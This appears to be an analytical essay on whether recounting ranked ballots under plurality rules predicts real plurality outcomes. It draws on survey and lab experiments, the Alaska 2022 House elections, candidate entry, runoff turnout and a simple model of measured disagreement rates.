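Simmons, Gutierrez and Transue (2022) used a national survey experiment to test whether voters' first choices depend on the voting rule. They randomly gave respondents either a plurality ballot or a ranked one for the 2020 presidential election, listing Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Jo Jorgensen of the Libertarian Party and Howie Hawkins of the Green Party. According to FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, nearly twice as many people chose a minor candidate in the ranked-ballot group as in the plurality group. This does not show that the winner changed.

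If desertion explains the whole difference, a little under half of the people who would have ranked a minor candidate first voted for Biden or Trump on the plurality ballot. At that rate, the challenger would still lose every contest in the table above, though only narrowly in Ireland. A probability model in the same study estimates a much larger effect, a nearly 400% increase in the likelihood of choosing a minor candidate. That would mean a desertion rate of almost 80%, enough to change the plurality winner in Ireland, San Francisco and Burlington.

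Both rates are probably too high for contests like these. Everyone knew that Jorgensen and Hawkins would lose, but the third candidate in a close local race often has a real chance, so that candidate's supporters have less reason to vote for someone else.

Evidence from real elections also suggests that IRV helps minor candidates somewhat. *Insights from Maine and Other States*, a summary of Cerrone and McClintock's research, covers 12 competitive federal elections in 2020. Independents and minor parties did better under IRV than under plurality or a runoff, but still did poorly. With so few contests, the difference could easily be due to the candidates or the states rather than the voting method.

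Having the same people vote under both rules measures desertion more directly. Joseph Anthony and David Kimball did this with 1,000 Americans shortly before the 2020 election, using five presidential candidates and putting the two ballots in random order. However, the Electoral Reform Research Group's *Ranked Choice Voting is an Acquired Taste* reports respondents' opinions of the rules, not how their votes changed. Most respondents (78%) preferred the single vote. Supporters of minor candidates rated it less fair than other voters did, as one would expect if some of them felt pressure to abandon their favourite.

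#### Charity elections at a university

Liu (2024), in *Vote to Give*, held elections with real prizes. In September and October 2024, undergraduates at Texas A&M University voted in weekly contests among three charities, with $500 for each winner. Of the 1,963 students who took part, Liu randomly assigned 665 to plurality and 733 to IRV. The other 565 ranked the charities on a placebo ballot, but only their first choices counted.

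Plurality and IRV elected different charities in two of the first four rounds. In the third round, plurality voters chose Cool Earth, a climate charity, over two charities for veterans, Homes for Our Troops and Disabled American Veterans. Under IRV, most voters who ranked Homes for Our Troops first ranked Disabled American Veterans second, and Disabled American Veterans won. In the fourth round, Samaritan's Purse, an evangelical aid organisation, won under plurality because Planned Parenthood and the National Women's Law Center split the vote. Planned Parenthood won under IRV.

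Two rounds in four is not a natural rate of disagreement, because Liu chose these two rounds as likely to split the vote, after surveying 426 other students and simulating all 455 possible sets of three charities. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether recounts can predict real plurality votes. Simulations based on the students' stated rankings predicted the winner in 11 of 12 elections across the three kinds of ballot. In nine of them, the predicted vote shares did not differ significantly from the real ones.

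Plurality voters therefore behaved much as a recount assumes. But they had no polls in these rounds and did not know in advance which charities would be on the ballot, so they had little chance to work out which charity to abandon. Voters in a public election, by contrast, may have months of polls and campaign advertising.

#### Are first choices under IRV sincere?

A recount is easiest to defend if people rank their true favourite first. FairVote reports that 67% of voters surveyed in Utah cities in 2023 said IRV made them more likely to vote for their favourite. This is a self-report, and it also implies that many of them would have voted differently under plurality.

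Experiments suggest that ranked ballots do not always reflect voters' sincere preferences. Simmons and Waterbury ran a survey experiment on a US Senate election. According to the abstract in Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked-choice voting (RCV)*, they found that IRV may reduce both sincere and strategic voting compared with plurality, and leave voters less certain how to choose. In a laboratory experiment, Dellis and Kröger (2024) found that the complexity of IRV made strategic voting harder, but participants tended to use a rule of thumb instead of voting sincerely.

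Other parts of voters' behaviour seem to change less. *Information and Ranked Choice Voting* (Ntounias 2022) found in a preregistered survey experiment that voters did not search for information differently under IRV. Respondents looked at a median of two candidate profiles. The Electoral Reform Research Group's *Ranked Choice Voting is No Refuge for Extreme Candidates* describes another experiment, in which Melissa Baker presented a hypothetical candidate and varied the candidate's ideology and the voting rule. FairVote reports that respondents did not think extreme candidates were more electable under IRV. Desertion depends on judgements of electability, so this is weak evidence that changing the rule would not alter which candidates voters take seriously.

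### How much voters gain from strategy

Under plurality, a voter whose favourite cannot win has an obvious reason to vote for one of the two leaders instead. The same voter can usually rank the favourite first under IRV and still help one of the leaders with a lower ranking. Voters can still act strategically under IRV, because first-choice votes can put a weak candidate in the final round in place of a stronger one.

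Eggers and Nowacki, in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, estimated these incentives from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters. For each voter, they compared the expected benefit of a sincere ballot with that of the best possible ballot, given some uncertainty about the result. When voters could predict the result fairly well and few others voted strategically, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times as large under plurality as under instant-runoff. The gap widened when voters were less certain or more of them voted strategically.

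When predictions were good and everyone else voted sincerely, more voters on average could benefit from voting strategically under IRV than under plurality, though each gained less. These opportunities mostly disappeared when predictions became less precise or other voters also acted strategically. Eggers and Nowacki reached the same main conclusions when they allowed the voting rule to affect voters' preferences or the number of parties.

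*The probability of casting a pivotal vote* reports simulations in which a single vote was about equally likely to decide the election under either rule, and suggests that opportunities for strategy may therefore be similar. This is compatible with Eggers and Nowacki's result, because a decisive IRV ballot can be sincere, while a plurality voter may have to abandon a favourite to cast a decisive vote. For a recount, the gain from abandoning a favourite matters more than the chance of casting a decisive vote, and Eggers and Nowacki measured that gain directly. Neither study shows how many people actually vote strategically.

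Candidates have strategic choices too. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) simulated eight voting rules with three models of the electorate. Plurality was the most vulnerable to voters abandoning their favourites and to losing candidates withdrawing to change the winner. IRV was the least vulnerable to strategic voting overall.

When IRV does reward strategy, the strategy is often strange. In San Francisco's District 7, the first-round leader, Engardio, lost to Melgar. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, calculate that Engardio needed 2,192 more first-choice votes to win. But he would also have won if the third candidate, Nguyen, had received 798 more, because officials would then have eliminated Melgar, the stronger opponent, instead of Nguyen. A campaign could hardly have relied on this before the election, since misjudging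 the transfers might have elected Nguyen.

#### Alaska votes again

Alaska's US House election in November 2022 was a rare chance to see whether voters adjust to an earlier result. The same three main candidates had run in August, when Nick Begich, the Condorcet winner, finished third and Sarah Palin lost to Mary Peltola. Voters who mainly wanted to defeat Peltola therefore had a reason to switch from Palin to Begich.

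| Share of first choices | August 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 40.2% | 48.8% |
| Palin | 31.3% | 25.7% |
| Begich | 28.5% | 23.3% |

Palin's lead over Begich barely changed, from 2.7 points in August to 2.4. Begich again finished third, and Peltola beat Palin by about 55% to 45%. There is no sign that many voters switched from Palin to Begich, even though that would have been the most obvious response to the August result.

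The comparison is limited because about 40% more people voted in November, a Libertarian was also on the ballot, and Peltola was now the incumbent. Some voters may also have switched in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. FairVote's analysis implies that Peltola would have beaten Begich head-to-head in November, so moving to Begich would not have defeated her this time. The election suggests that voters are slow to change their first choices under IRV, but it provides little evidence of what they would do under plurality, where the reason to desert a weak candidate is much easier to see.

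### Who would have run?

Candidates can prevent a split vote by withdrawing before the election. Under plurality, an alliance like the one between Hannah Pingree, Shenna Bellows and Troy Jackson in Maine's 2026 primary for governor would have required two of them to withdraw, and they might not have agreed on which two. Recounting the ballots under plurality rules keeps all three in the race, so Nirav Shah, the first-round leader, gets the full benefit of the split.

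Party primaries often limit each party to one candidate in a plurality general election. If a primary had chosen a single Democratic nominee in Pierce County in 2008, Shawn Bunney would have faced one Democrat instead of two, and the ballots suggest that either Democrat would have won. The county's most famous come-from-behind win under IRV may therefore have had the same winner under plurality with party primaries.

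IRV seems to attract more candidates, but the evidence is weak. Kimball and Anthony found that the number of council candidates in Minneapolis almost doubled between 2005 and 2013, after the city adopted IRV. Ballotpedia quotes this finding from a report by Lee Drutman and Maresa Strano, who describe the local data as thin and mostly correlational. A before-and-after comparison in one city cannot distinguish the effect of IRV from the effects of open seats, local issues or the end of a separate primary.

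Glenn Wright, Benjamin Reilly and David Lublin compared Alaska's elections before and after the state simultaneously introduced IRV and a primary open to all parties, including rematches between the same candidates. More extreme candidates ran after the reform, but the winners were more likely to be centrists. The open primary, rather than IRV, could explain much of this, since it let several candidates from one party reach the general election.

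Survey experiments have also tested how different messages about IRV affect people's interest in running. New America's *Candidates and Campaigns* describes some in which a message that IRV helps women and people of colour increased interest among white respondents but, in a separate national sample, reduced it among Latinos. Interest expressed in a survey is weak evidence that someone will become a candidate.

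Some people may not vote if their preferred candidate doesn't run. In FairVote's *Most 2024 third-party voters support ranked choice voting*, a poll of people who had voted for minor candidates for president, 13% said they would not have voted if only the two major candidates had run. Supporters of Jill Stein, Chase Oliver and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. all preferred Trump to Kamala Harris. Many people had assumed that Stein, the Green candidate, was taking votes from Harris, so guesses about which major candidate would gain if a minor candidate didn't run can be wrong.

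The rule may also affect who votes. In Liu's experiment, 22.1% of new voters under IRV returned for the next contest, compared with 16.2% under plurality and 14.8% with the placebo ballot. The placebo result suggests that how the ballots were counted, not the chance to rank, made the difference. The increase came mainly from people who had ranked the winner second, perhaps because they felt their ballots had mattered. Outside the laboratory, Dowling, Tolbert and colleagues found higher turnout in places with IRV, but those places may already have had more engaged voters.

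Campaigns also influence the lower rankings. When Bruce Poliquin suggested in Maine in 2022 that supporters could give him several rankings and rank no one else, the share of voters who did so rose by 11 percentage points, according to FairVote's *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots*. The suggestion neither hurt him nor won him more votes. In a closer contest, similar advice could exhaust enough ballots to keep a first-round leader from being overtaken.

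### Why leaders lose more often in runoffs

A single plurality election is the wrong comparison for many American cities because, according to FairVote, most places that adopted IRV had previously held two rounds of voting. FairVote estimates that the first-round leader loses 33% of congressional primary runoffs, compared with 9% of the IRV contests that go past the first round. FairVote favours replacing runoffs with IRV, but its estimate does not clearly support this, since it implies that trailing candidates have a better chance of winning in runoffs.

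One reason for the difference is turnout. FairVote reports that turnout typically falls by nearly 40% between the two rounds, and Landsman's FairVote article *Texas primary runoffs show why ranked choice voting is a better way* gives an average fall of 45.9% for Texas primaries. The first-round leader can then lose even if no one changes their mind. Suppose the first round ends 40% to 35%, with 25% for other candidates whose supporters split evenly between the top two. IRV elects the leader by 52.5% to 47.5%. But if half of the leader's supporters, 60% of the rival's and 40% of the others return for a runoff, the rival wins by 26 votes to 25 for every 100 cast in the first round.

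Something like this happened in the 2018 Democratic primary for Texas's 21st Congressional District. Joseph Kopser had 14,787 votes in the first round, almost 1,000 fewer than Mary Street Wilson. Kopser won the runoff by more than ten points with only 14,706 votes, so Wilson's total must have fallen by more than 3,500, to at most about 12,000. Under IRV a finalist's total never falls, so 14,706 votes would not have been enough for Kopser to overtake Wilson.

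The second campaign may also change minds. Kopser and Wilson had 77 days between the rounds for new endorsements, advertising and debates. Voters who had paid little attention to either finalist could compare the two directly. An IRV ballot records only what those voters thought on the first election day, and many rank neither finalist.

The contests also differ. Primary voters choose within one party, so party loyalty does not keep a leader's supporters from switching. Strong incumbents often win outright, so the contests that go to a runoff probably include many open seats with several serious candidates. Maine's 2026 IRV primaries had similar fields, and leaders lost both of the major Democratic contests. Some of the gap between 33% and 9% would therefore remain even if turnout and opinions stayed the same between rounds.

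Researchers can't divide the 24-point gap among these causes from the totals alone. They would need ranked ballots from the first round of the same runoffs. They could then see how often transfers reversed the lead, and attribute the other reversals to turnout and the second campaign. Without those ballots, the runoff rate is poor evidence about IRV and plurality. It does suggest that a city replacing runoffs with IRV might see its first-round leaders win more often.

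### How far behaviour could move the rate

The two kinds of error in a recount can partly cancel out. Let *p* be the measured rate of disagreement. Suppose that in a share *x* of those contests, plurality voters or candidates would have adjusted and elected the IRV winner anyway. Suppose also that in a share *y* of the contests where the recount finds agreement, real plurality behaviour would have produced a different winner. The true rate of disagreement is then

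*p*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*y*

With FairVote's 6% as the measured rate for American contests with three or more candidates, this gives:

| Measured disagreements that would vanish (*x*) | No hidden disagreements (*y* = 0) | *y* = 2% | *y* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| Half | 3.0% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| All | 0% | 1.9% | 4.7% |

Hidden disagreements have a large effect on the overall rate because there are nearly 16 measured agreements for every measured disagreement. If half of the measured disagreements vanished, a change of winner in only about 3% of the contests measured as agreements would bring the rate back to 6%.

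The evidence on desertion suggests that some of the measured disagreements would vanish, but probably not most. Removing the disagreement would have required many voters to desert in each of the six contests examined above, and in several it was hard to tell which candidate to desert. Decisions by parties and candidates could remove more disagreements, especially where a primary would have prevented the split. There is almost no evidence on *y*, because it depends on independents and minor candidates who did well under IRV but might have lost support, or never run, under plurality.

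The recounted agreement rate of about 94% therefore needs a margin of several percentage points in either direction when used to predict the effect of changing the rule, but the evidence here doesn't justify moving the 94% estimate itself far. An experiment like Liu's could narrow the margin if the contests were chosen at random, rather than for their split votes, and everyone saw poll results before voting.
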